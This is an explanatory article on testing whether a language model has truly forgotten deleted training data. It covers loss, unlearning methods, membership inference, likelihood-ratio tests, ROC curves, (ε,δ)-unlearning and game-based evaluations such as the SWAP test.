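# Likelihood-ratio tests as a standard for whether a language model has forgotten data

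## What it means for a language model to forget data

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) cites statutes in the European Union, California and Canada that let people ask a company to erase their personal data. Even after the company deletes a file, a model trained on it may still reproduce parts of it. Training a new model without the data would solve this problem, but it can be expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Developers therefore look for cheaper ways to edit the trained model, and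 then someone has to check whether the edit worked. One check, drawn from statistics, measures how often an adversary can tell the edited model from a model that never had the data.

### Probability and loss

A language model predicts the next piece of text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show how these predictions add up to a probability for a whole text: multiply them together. For a text of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ,

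P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar reads "given". Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, each in the light of the tokens before it. The text as a whole then has probability 0.004.

Products like this shrink as texts get longer, so a long text looks improbable merely because it is long. The usual remedy is to take the logarithm of each token's probability, flip the sign, and average over the tokens. The result is the loss on the text:

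loss = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)].

For the four-token text, the loss is about 1.38, using natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as the probability of a token approaches zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (here about 4) and ranks texts in the same order.

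To train a model, the developer runs a batch of text through it, computes the average loss, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training repeats it many times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already has its general training, using a smaller and more specialised dataset, such as a hospital's patient letters.

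Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text. It doesn't always, because each step lowers the average loss over a batch, later steps can undo some of the gain, and a text that was already predictable has little room to improve. Part of the drop comes from general improvement. A model trained on a thousand patient letters gets better at predicting patient letters in general, including ones outside the thousand. The rest is specific to the text. A letter may contain a telephone number that nothing in the other letters would help to predict, so if the loss on that number falls, that letter is the cause. Unlearning concerns differences like this one, which particular data made.

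### Which data, and which models

The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model was trained on both sets. The developer applies an unlearning method to it to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the usual standard of comparison, so unlearning has succeeded to the extent that the unlearned model resembles the retrained model.

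Hayes and colleagues list three requirements common to most work on unlearning: a method should be more efficient than retraining, bring the model close to the retrained one, and leave performance on other tasks roughly unchanged. Efficiency is the easiest to measure. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition on removing people's photographs from an age-guessing model, in which the organisers excluded any method that took more than roughly a fifth of the time of retraining. Closeness to the retrained model is much harder to measure, and there is no agreed way to do it.

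Most tests compare the probabilities the two models assign to a text, because comparing their weights works badly, as Hayes and colleagues explain. A neural network's internal units can be reordered without changing the function it computes, so two models can have very different weights and still behave identically. It is also unclear how small a distance between the weights would be small enough.

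Forgetting data in this sense is narrower than forgetting a fact. If a patient's illness also appears in a newspaper article in the retain set, a retrained model may well state it when asked, and an unlearned model that does the same has not failed by this standard. People also ask developers to remove facts or abilities outright. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that such requests may not correspond to any identifiable part of the training data, and that they need a different point of reference.

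### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that could just as well have come from training without the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that set does this trivially, but Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to do it with less computation. They divide the training data into separate shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete an item, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it. They also add each shard's data in slices and save a copy of the model before each one, so retraining can restart from the last copy saved before the deleted item was added.

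How much time this saves depends on the task. On a simple dataset of shopping records, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times faster than by full retraining and lost under two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting a prediction as right if the correct label was among the top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

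Sharding is even less practical for language models. It requires training and running a whole collection of them, and if the forget set is scattered over most of the shards, nearly all of them need retraining anyway. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, judges the overhead of sharding prohibitive at the scale of large language models.

The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which modifies the original model to try to bring it closer to the retrained one. Three methods are common.

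Gradient ascent reverses the usual training updates so that they raise the model's loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon starts producing gibberish.

Fine-tuning on the retain set means further training the model on the data the developer is allowed to keep. Some developers use only this method, hoping the model will lose what it learned from the forget set. Others combine it with gradient ascent to preserve the model's other abilities.

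Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimization, which treats each text in the forget set as an example of what the model should not produce and lowers its probability relative to the original model. This effect weakens as the probability falls. According to their analysis, the model therefore drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

The difference shows up on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods had difficulty forgetting a tenth of the data, while Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results forgetting half of it with negative preference optimization. That judgment already involves a comparison with a retrained model, because TOFU uses one to score the quality of forgetting. None of the three methods comes with a proof that the influence of the forget set is gone, so tests are needed.

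### Why there is no single retrained model

Training is random, so training twice on the same retain set produces two different models, and "the retrained model" is only a convenient shorthand. The weights start at random values, and the data is fed in in a random order, which also makes the contents of each batch random. A less obvious source of randomness, noted by Bourtoule and colleagues, is that large training runs split the work over many processors, which may finish in a different order each time.

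van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give an idea of how different. They studied small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. The runs at a given size used the same data and the same settings, and differed only in the initial weights and in how the data was shuffled into batches. Overall accuracy was much the same from run to run, apart from two runs at the largest size, in which the loss had spiked during training. But on individual multiple-choice questions the runs agreed only moderately, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement on a standard scale. For unlearning the second result is the more important one, because a forget set consists of individual items. Two retrained models with the same test score can give quite different probabilities to one patient's letter.

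For this reason, Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning in terms of distributions. Training on all the data and then unlearning, repeated with fresh randomness each time, produces one distribution of models. Repeatedly training on the retain set alone produces another. Unlearning is exact when the two distributions are identical. A difference between one unlearned model and one retrained model therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed, since two retrained models would differ as well. As Xu and colleagues point out, exact unlearning requires equal distributions, so agreement between the two models on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish it.

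The unlearned side has two sources of chance, the original training run and the unlearning run that follows it. Experimenters often vary only the second, because it is cheap: they train one original model and unlearn from it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show what this misses. Suppose an experimenter trains I original models, runs the unlearning method J times on each, and averages some score over all the results. The variance of that average is

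(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the part of the variation that comes from the original training and σ²_unlearn the part that comes from unlearning. More unlearning runs shrink the second term only. With a single original model, the first term stays at full size however large J becomes.

In image-classification experiments with 75 training runs and ten unlearning runs on each, Lanyon and colleagues found that for most methods, scores varied more because of the training run than because of the unlearning run. They saw the same sensitivity to the training run in a small language model on TOFU. Fine-tuning a new original model there took roughly ten minutes, so at that scale there is little reason to use only one. In the image experiments, scores for retrained models also typically varied less from run to run than scores for unlearned models. This matters for testing because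 two distributions with the same average can still be easy to tell apart if one is much wider.

(Whether retraining is the right target at all is a separate dispute, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) announces its position in its title.)

### Membership inference, and the trace a high loss leaves

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes the simplest version. Models tend to give higher probability to texts they trained on, so the attacker guesses that the texts with the highest probability were in the training set. In practice, the attacker chooses a threshold and counts every text with a loss below it as a member.

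*TRAP* (2026) notes that a fixed loss threshold cannot separate text that is easy for every model from text that is easy because this model trained on it. For example, the consent paragraph at the top of every letter from a hospital is so predictable that it has a low loss under any competent model, whether or not a particular letter was in the training data. A low loss is therefore informative only when compared with the loss the same text would have had if the model had not trained on it. The likelihood-ratio test makes that comparison precise.

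In the hospital example, the hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patients' records, and one patient asks it to remove hers. The original model has a loss of 1.1 on her record (the numbers here are invented). When the hospital retrains the model without her record, the loss is between 2.8 and 3.4, depending on the run.

Suppose the hospital first trains the model to decline every question about her. The probability the model assigns to her record may hardly change, so anyone who can read that probability could still find a loss near 1.1, far below anything a retrained model would give. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, and they do not count refusal alone as evidence of removal.

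So the hospital switches to gradient ascent and drives the loss on her record up to 9. A model that had never trained on the record would have a loss of about 3 on it, as on any other patient record. A loss of 9 therefore shows that the hospital tried to remove the record, which means the record was in the training data. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, names both failures: under-unlearning, where the loss stays too low, and over-unlearning, where it becomes abnormally large. It also gives a medical example of why this matters. If a model is for diagnosing a particular disease, knowing that a patient's record was in the training data may be enough to connect her with the disease, even if nobody recovers any of the record's text.

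Over-unlearning also happens in experiments. Xu and colleagues discuss a comparison on TOFU that included gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The method strongly suppressed the forget set but scored poorly on privacy, because the model's behaviour had moved away from that of the retrained reference. Its ranking improved when privacy was left out of the overall score. An evaluation that only rewards high loss on the forget set will therefore favour methods that move a model away from the retrained reference in this way.

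An observer has even more information if they queried the model both before and after the deletion, a case Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*. The loss on the patient's record rises sharply between the two queries, while the loss on a record that was never in the data stays roughly the same.

An ordinary membership inference attack distinguishes texts a model was trained on from texts it was not. After unlearning, the developer admits to having trained on the forget set but claims to have undone the effect, so Hayes and colleagues argue that the attack needs adapting. The adversary gets a model and the patient's record, and may know how the hospital trains its models and which unlearning method it uses. The adversary must then determine whether the hospital trained this model on the record and later unlearned it, or never trained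 the model on the record.

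## The best possible test and its error rates

Suppose the adversary can measure only the model's loss on the patient's record. If the hospital retrained the model without the record, the loss follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.2, where the spread comes from randomness in training. If the hospital trained on the record and then unlearned it a little too aggressively, the loss is normal with mean 3.3 and the same standard deviation. These numbers are invented for the example, and we assume the adversary knows both distributions. The adversary measures a loss of 3.4 and must decide whether the model was retrained without the record or trained on it and then unlearned.

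### Two kinds of error

A test is a rule, chosen in advance, that gives a verdict for every loss the adversary might observe. The null hypothesis is that the model never trained on the record, so the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that the adversary flags as unlearned. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unlearned models that the adversary mistakes for retrained ones. The true positive rate (TPR), or power, is 1 − FNR.

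If the adversary flags every model with a loss above 3.3 as unlearned, the FPR is 6.7% and the TPR is 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 3.0 raises the TPR to 93%, but also flags half of all retrained models as unlearned. The two bell curves overlap, so no cut-off eliminates both errors.

*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) laid the foundations of this approach. Neyman and Pearson took up the old question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one, and answered that mathematics can control the two risks but the investigator has to choose the balance. They also warned that error rates describe how a rule performs over many uses. An FPR of 1% means that the adversary would wrongly flag one retrained model in a hundred in the long run. It does not mean that a particular flagged model is 99% likely to be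 an unlearned one.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

An adversary who tolerates an FPR of 1% can choose from infinitely many rules with that rate. One flags losses above 3.465, another flags losses below 2.535, and a third flags losses in a band about 0.005 wide around 3.0. The first catches 20% of unlearned models, the second fewer than 0.01%, and the third about 0.3%.

What separates good rules from bad ones is the likelihood ratio. Write p₀(x) for the probability density of a loss x among retrained models and p₁(x) for its density among unlearned ones. In the example,

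p₁(x) / p₀(x) = exp{[(x − 3.0)² − (x − 3.3)²] / (2 × 0.2²)} = exp{7.5 × (x − 3.15)}.

The likelihood ratio is 1 at a loss of 3.15, halfway between the means. A loss of 3.4 is about 6.5 times as probable under unlearning as under retraining.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test that flags an observation whenever the likelihood ratio reaches some threshold k has at least as high a TPR as any other test with the same or a lower FPR. An adversary with a fixed limit on false positives therefore gets the most true positives by flagging the observations with the highest ratios.

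Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof. Let T(x) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio test flags x and 0 if it does not, and let T′(x) be the same for any rival test. Then for every x,

[T(x) − T′(x)] × [p₁(x) − k·p₀(x)] ≥ 0.

To see why, take an x where the second bracket is positive or zero. The ratio is at least k there, so T(x) is 1, and the first bracket cannot be negative. Where the second bracket is negative, T(x) is 0, and the first bracket cannot be positive. Summing over all x (or integrating, for a continuous quantity such as the loss) turns the densities into error rates:

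(TPR of T − TPR of T′) ≥ k × (FPR of T − FPR of T′).

If the rival test's FPR is no higher than T's, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the rival's TPR is also no higher than T's, which proves the lemma.

When the observation can take only a few values, there may be no threshold that gives an FPR of exactly 1%. Tossing a suitably weighted coin when the ratio equals the threshold fixes this, so the best test is in general randomised, as *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) notes.

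The lemma requires the adversary to know both distributions completely. Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis simple if it fully specifies the distribution and composite if it leaves something open, such as the standard deviation. In practice, a tester has to estimate the two distributions from a limited number of models, and a test based on the ratio of these estimates is not guaranteed to be the best one.

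The best test must also be defined against one fixed alternative, although the choice sometimes hardly matters. The cut-off of 3.465 depends only on the retrained models, and it gives the best test at 1% FPR whether unlearning moves the mean loss to 3.1, 3.3 or 9, provided the spread stays the same. But unlearning can also leave the loss too low. If the mean were 2.7, this test would catch fewer than one unlearned model in ten thousand, while flagging losses below 2.535 would catch 20%. Neyman and Pearson showed that no single test is best against alternatives on both sides. A tester who worries about both can allot half the false positives to each end, and will then catch about 14% of unlearned models whether the mean is 2.7 or 3.3. An adversary who knows the hospital's unlearning method can avoid this drop in the detection rate.

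### The ROC curve and total variation

Moving the cut-off from high to low gives every combination of FPR and TPR that the best test can reach. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) plots the FNR instead of the TPR, which turns the curve upside down, and calls the result the trade-off function.

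For two normal distributions with equal spreads, the curve has an exact formula. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal quantity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Let d be the distance between the means in standard deviations, here 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. A cut-off that gives the desired FPR lies Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) standard deviations above the retrained mean, so it lies d fewer above the unlearned mean. Hence

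TPR = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − d).

With an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and 1 − Φ(0.826) gives the TPR of about 20%.

Dong and colleagues describe a distance of 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At a distance of 3, an adversary can keep both error rates down to 7%, which they regard as basically no privacy. The example's distance of 1.5 is past the borderline.

Balanced accuracy, one of several common scores that summarise the curve in one number, is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. It equals the adversary's accuracy when the two kinds of model are equally common. The adversary maximises it by flagging a loss exactly when the ratio exceeds 1, which puts the cut-off at 3.15. The cut-off is 0.75 standard deviations from either mean, so the TPR is Φ(0.75), or 77.3%, the FPR is 22.7%, and the best balanced accuracy is about 77%.

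The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unlearned model has a higher loss than a randomly chosen retrained one. The unlearned model's loss minus the retrained model's is normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation √(0.2² + 0.2²), about 0.283, so the AUC is Φ(0.3 / 0.283), or about 0.86.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. An adversary can flag any set of outcomes, and the gap for that set is then TPR − FPR. The total variation distance is therefore the greatest height of the best ROC curve above the diagonal. In the example, that is 0.773 − 0.227, or about 0.55.

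Since FPR + FNR = 1 − (TPR − FPR), it follows at once that

smallest possible FPR + FNR = 1 − total variation distance.

This is Le Cam's relation. In the example, the errors add up to at least 0.45, whatever test the adversary uses. The relation also means that the best balanced accuracy is (1 + total variation) / 2. Because nobody can directly compute the distance between the two distributions of models, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use the relation to ask instead how well a test tells the distributions apart.

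### Equal averages, different spreads

So far a higher loss has always meant stronger evidence of unlearning, and that is why one cut-off was enough. Now suppose the unlearning method undershoots in some runs and overshoots in others. The losses of unlearned models average 3.0, exactly as for retrained models, but their standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Extra spread of this kind was typical in the image experiments by Lanyon and colleagues. The likelihood ratio becomes

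p₁(x) / p₀(x) = 0.5 × exp{9.375 × (x − 3.0)²}.

This likelihood ratio is lowest at a loss of 3.0 and rises in both directions, so unusually low and unusually high losses are both evidence of unlearning. The ratio exceeds 1 below 2.73 and above 3.27, and the most accurate test flags every loss in those two ranges. It has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 17%. Its balanced accuracy is 66%, compared with 58% for the best test that uses a single cut-off.

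The usual summaries can miss the difference entirely. The two average losses are identical, and an adversary who ranks models by their loss gets an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Ranking the same models by the likelihood ratio gives an AUC of 0.70, so this method did leave a trace.

Neyman and Pearson worked through this case in 1933 for a sample of any size. They also showed that a test chosen out of habit can miss more cases than the best test. For example, if five observations come from a normal distribution with a known mean, and the true standard deviation is twice the one under the null hypothesis, the best test misses 42% of such cases at an FPR of 1%. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which measures spread around the sample's own average and ignores the known mean, misses 49%.

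If unlearned models have the narrower spread, the best test instead flags losses between two thresholds. Triantafillou and colleagues found such distributions in the unlearning competition, where some methods produced more sharply peaked outputs than others and a single threshold did not always separate them from retrained models. They therefore tried many single thresholds and many pairs for each example, and kept whichever test best separated unlearned from retrained models.

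### (ε,δ)-unlearning

A developer who wants to guarantee that unlearning works needs a limit that holds for every test. The usual one comes from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals in a dataset, which limits how much the results of a computation can depend on one person's record. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues use, the training data and the forget set are fixed. An unlearning method satisfies (ε,δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

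P(unlearned model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in R) + δ, and

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in R) + δ.

The factor e^ε limits how much more probable any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. It is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 20 for ε = 3. The δ is a further amount of probability added to this limit. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. A method that unlearns perfectly but does nothing in one run out of a thousand satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, so the guarantee is weak unless δ is small. Certified unlearning, as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) defines it, is more demanding because the limits must hold for every forget set the developer might receive.

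The definition translates directly into error rates. Let R be the set of models that a test flags. The probability that an unlearned model falls in R is then the TPR, or 1 − FNR, and the probability that a retrained model does is the FPR. The first inequality becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, or

FNR + e^ε·FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Now let R be the set of models that the test does not flag. The second inequality becomes 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε·FNR + δ, or

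FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved the converse in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. If every test obeys both limits, the definition holds. Either hypothesis can be the null, because swapping the hypotheses only swaps the inequalities.

On a graph of FNR against FPR, the limits are two straight lines, and no test can fall below either. They cross where both error rates equal (1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0, both rates are 27% at that point, so no test can have a balanced accuracy above 73%. For the same ε and δ, a test with an FPR of 1% can have a TPR of at most 2.7%.

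Each point on an ROC curve therefore sets a minimum for ε. In the example with means of 3.0 and 3.3, an FPR of 1% came with a TPR of 20%. With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 0.204 / 0.01, so ε must be at least about 3. Other points on the same curve give other minimums:

| Cut-off on the loss | FPR | TPR | Smallest ε possible at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 22.7% | 77.3% | 1.2 |
| 3.26 | 10% | 59% | 1.8 |
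| 3.47 | 1% | 20% | 3.0 |
| 3.62 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 4.0 |
| 3.74 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.9 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is exp{7.5 × (x − 3.15)}, which grows without limit as the loss x increases, so for any ε there are losses at which it exceeds e^ε. Two normal distributions with different means and the same spread therefore satisfy no finite ε at δ = 0, however close their means are. For ε = 10, the ratio exceeds e^ε only at losses above 4.48, and although fewer than two unlearned models in a billion have such a loss, that is enough to break the guarantee.

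A positive δ covers such rare events. The smallest δ that works for a given ε is the largest value of TPR − e^ε·FPR over all tests. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, point out that the test reaching this maximum is again a likelihood-ratio test, with its threshold at e^ε. For two normals, Dong and colleagues give the result in closed form:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/d + d/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/d − d/2).

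With d = 1.5, this gives a δ of 0.55 at ε = 0, which is the total variation distance. The smallest δ falls to 0.32 at ε = 1, 0.046 at ε = 3, and 0.0016 at ε = 5. A hospital that wanted a δ of one in 100,000 would have to accept an ε of about 7.

A single pair of values describes this curve poorly. Setting ε = 3 and δ = 0 allows a test with both error rates below 5%, but the best test in the example cannot get both below 22.7%. Some researchers therefore prefer to state the guarantee as a whole curve. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) require that unlearned and retrained models be at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions a given distance apart. They analyse a method that takes one step of Newton's method, a standard optimisation procedure, and then adds normally distributed noise. One step is enough under their definition,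 whereas an earlier analysis based on ε alone needed at least two. They attribute the difference to ε being poorly suited to the added noise, which means the developer has to add too much of it. Their proof covers regression-type models, not neural networks, but the table shows the same mismatch between ε and normal distributions. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the criterion from one model to the whole sequence of models that a developer releases as deletion requests arrive.

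### Why low false positive rates matter

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and the two cases as equally common. Often neither is true. Suppose someone tests the records of 10,000 people on the hospital's model to find former patients. The hospital unlearned the records of 100 of them and never trained on the others, and every record behaves like the one in the example with means of 3.0 and 3.3. The cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, 3.15, flags 77 of the former patients and more than 2,200 other people, so only about 3% of the people flagged are former patients. At an FPR of 0.1%, the test flags only five or six former patients and about ten other people, so more than a third of those flagged are former patients.

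In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that a privacy attack should be judged by its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time on each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does any real damage, because it is certain about a few people.

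A real attack shows the same problem. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and used a simple loss threshold to guess which pictures had been in the training set. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Even among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% had been in the training set. The attack's accuracy came from pictures with very high losses, which were reliably not in the training set.

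Balanced accuracy can rank two unlearning methods in the wrong order for someone who needs to be nearly certain that a model has been unlearned. The best test reaches a balanced accuracy of 77% on the method that shifted the mean and 66% on the method that widened the spread. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches about 20% of unlearned models in both cases. At 0.1%, it catches 5.6% after the shift but 10% after the widening, which makes the second method's models easier to detect.

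Low false positive rates (FPRs) are hard to measure. With 100 retrained models, an FPR of 1% depends on a single model, so any ε computed from it needs wide confidence limits. The rest of the curve is also useful for finding out how a method handles typical records, rather than whether it ever reveals one.

### From weights to outputs

An adversary may hold the model's weights or may only be able to send it prompts and read the replies. Someone with the weights can run the model on any prompts and apply whatever test an outsider would have applied to the replies. They can therefore achieve any pair of error rates the outsider can, and no test on the replies can beat the best test on the weights. Dong and colleagues prove this result, called the post-processing property, for any procedure applied to the released result, including random ones such as sampling text.

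Outputs can reveal much less. If the hospital's system reports only whether the loss on the record is above 3.0, the best balanced accuracy in the example with shifted means drops only from 77% to 72%. But at an FPR of 1%, the TPR falls from 20% to 1.9%. Retrained models exceed 3.0 half the time, so to keep the FPR at 1%, an adversary can flag only a random one in fifty of the "above 3.0" answers.

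The 77% limit applies to tests that use only the exact loss, which is one output of the model. Losses on other texts could add information. If four records each showed the same shift, and their losses varied independently, the separation would double to 3 standard deviations and the best balanced accuracy would rise to 93%. The ideal test would use the likelihood ratio of the complete set of weights, but Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that this is intractable because models have so many weights. They use losses on the forget set instead.

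If a method satisfies (ε,δ)-unlearning, then by post-processing, every test on its models' outputs must obey the same limits on the two errors. A test on outputs that breaks these limits therefore refutes the claimed ε, which is how Sarmasarkar and colleagues check developers' claims. Staying within the limits does not confirm the claim, because a better test, or one on the weights, might still break them.

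When an adversary can see a model's outputs but not its weights, how much protection this gives depends on who picks the inputs. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* for linear regression, which is simple enough to allow exact answers. If the adversary picks the input, a single output can in the worst case reveal as much as all the weights would. If the owner feeds the model random inputs, keeps them secret and releases only a few outputs, the adversary learns less than the weights would reveal.

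## Which two cases the adversary must tell apart

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and papers on unlearning disagree about which two. The differences are easiest to see if we write each test as a game of the kind used in cryptography. A challenger flips a coin, sets up one of two situations depending on the result, and gives the adversary some evidence. The adversary wins by guessing how the coin fell. Winning more than half the time shows that the two situations differ, but what this implies about forgetting depends on which two situations the game uses.

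| Game | The adversary receives | Winning shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Original or retrained | a text, and either the original model or a retrained one | training on the text left a trace |
| Unlearned or retrained | a text, and either an unlearned model or a retrained one | the unlearned model differs from a retrained one on this text |
| Forgotten or unseen | an unlearned model, and either a forgotten text or one it never trained on | the model's outputs differ between the two groups of texts |
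| Three-way | as above, but the text may also come from the retain set | the outputs differ between at least two of the three groups |

The original-or-retrained game can catch a hospital that promised to delete a record but did nothing. It cannot evaluate an unlearning method because it includes no unlearned model. It is still worth running first, since an attack that fails to tell the original model from the retrained one is unlikely to detect a record that was only partly removed.

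The unlearned-or-retrained game matches the definition of (ε,δ)-unlearning, but an adversary can win it without learning anything about the deleted record. For example, if the unlearning method adds noise to the weights, the adversary might recognise the noise. Pandey and colleagues avoid this by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to delete.

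Hayes and colleagues describe the unlearned-or-retrained game in their introduction but formally define the forgotten-or-unseen game. The challenger unlearns a forget set, then sends the adversary the unlearned model and either a forgotten example or a fresh one from the same source. The premise, stated in *SMI* (2026), is that properly removed data should look like data the model never trained on. This game is popular because it requires only one unlearned model and no retraining.

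Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, have names for this difference. A fixed-data audit keeps the data the same and changes the model, as in the first two games. A fixed-model audit keeps the model the same and changes the data, as in the last two. (Their own fixed-data audit is the original-or-retrained game, so it never scores an unlearned model.)

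Chen, Cheng and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers show that an attack can be good at one kind of audit and mediocre at the other. The BlindMI One-class attack reached 68% accuracy at separating training images from other images on a single model, well behind the best attack's 82%. When it had to judge the same images on the original and retrained models, it came first, with an average of 91%. Their fixed-model audit also compared each attack's accuracy on an unlearned model with its accuracy on a retrained one, and which of two unlearning methods looked better depended on the attack.

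### When the two groups of texts differ

In the forgotten-or-unseen game, unlike the fixed-data games, the adversary can beat chance by detecting differences between the two groups that have nothing to do with whether the model trained on them. Suppose the hospital deletes letters written in 2019 and uses letters from 2025 as the unseen group. The newer letters mention drugs that hardly appear in the training data. A model retrained without either group has an average loss of 2.8 on the old letters and 3.2 on the new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between letters in each group (the numbers are invented). An adversary who calls every letter with a loss below 3.0 "forgotten" and the rest "unseen" is right 69% of the time, only because the loss differs with the letters' date.

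The same mismatch can hide a real failure. Suppose the two groups are swapped, so that the hospital deletes the 2025 letters, and the method leaves enough of a trace to lower their average loss from 3.2 to 2.8. Both groups then have the same average loss, and the adversary can do no better than guess. In the unlearned-or-retrained game, the adversary would compare losses on the same 2025 letters under the two models and see the 0.4 drop.

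One remedy is to choose at random, before training, which letters will be forgotten and which will stay unseen. Researchers can do this in an experiment, but a hospital that receives a deletion request cannot, because the patient has already chosen the letter.

### A game that retraining always passes

Tu, Hu and Ma turned this remedy into a scoring system in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. They wanted a version of the forgotten-or-unseen game in which exact retraining provably gets a perfect score.

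The game begins by randomly splitting a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The forget and test sets are the same size, and a parameter α fixes the forget set's share of the training data. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. A coin flip decides whether the adversary will draw items from the forget set or the test set. The adversary can query the model and draw as many items as it likes, all from that one set. It must then say which set they came from. Sensitive items can be given a higher chance of being drawn, so that failing to forget them counts for more.

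The adversary's advantage is the gap between its true and false positive rates, averaged over all possible splits:

advantage = | average over splits of [P(says "forgotten" | forget set) − P(says "forgotten" | test set)] |.

The unlearning quality is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve.

Exact retraining scores 1 because every split has a counterpart with the forget and test sets swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, which is the same in both. Suppose an adversary answers "forgotten" for 70% of draws from one group of letters and 40% of draws from the other. The gap between the forget and test sets is +30 points in one split and −30 points in its counterpart, so the average is zero. Any difference in topic or date between the groups cancels in the same way.

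Nobody can train a model for every possible split, so Tu and colleagues use one split and then swap its forget and test sets, which they call the SWAP test. Two random splits would not work because some items would be in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. An adversary with a list of these items could keep drawing until one came up, and would then always be right without looking at the model, even if the unlearning method were exact retraining.

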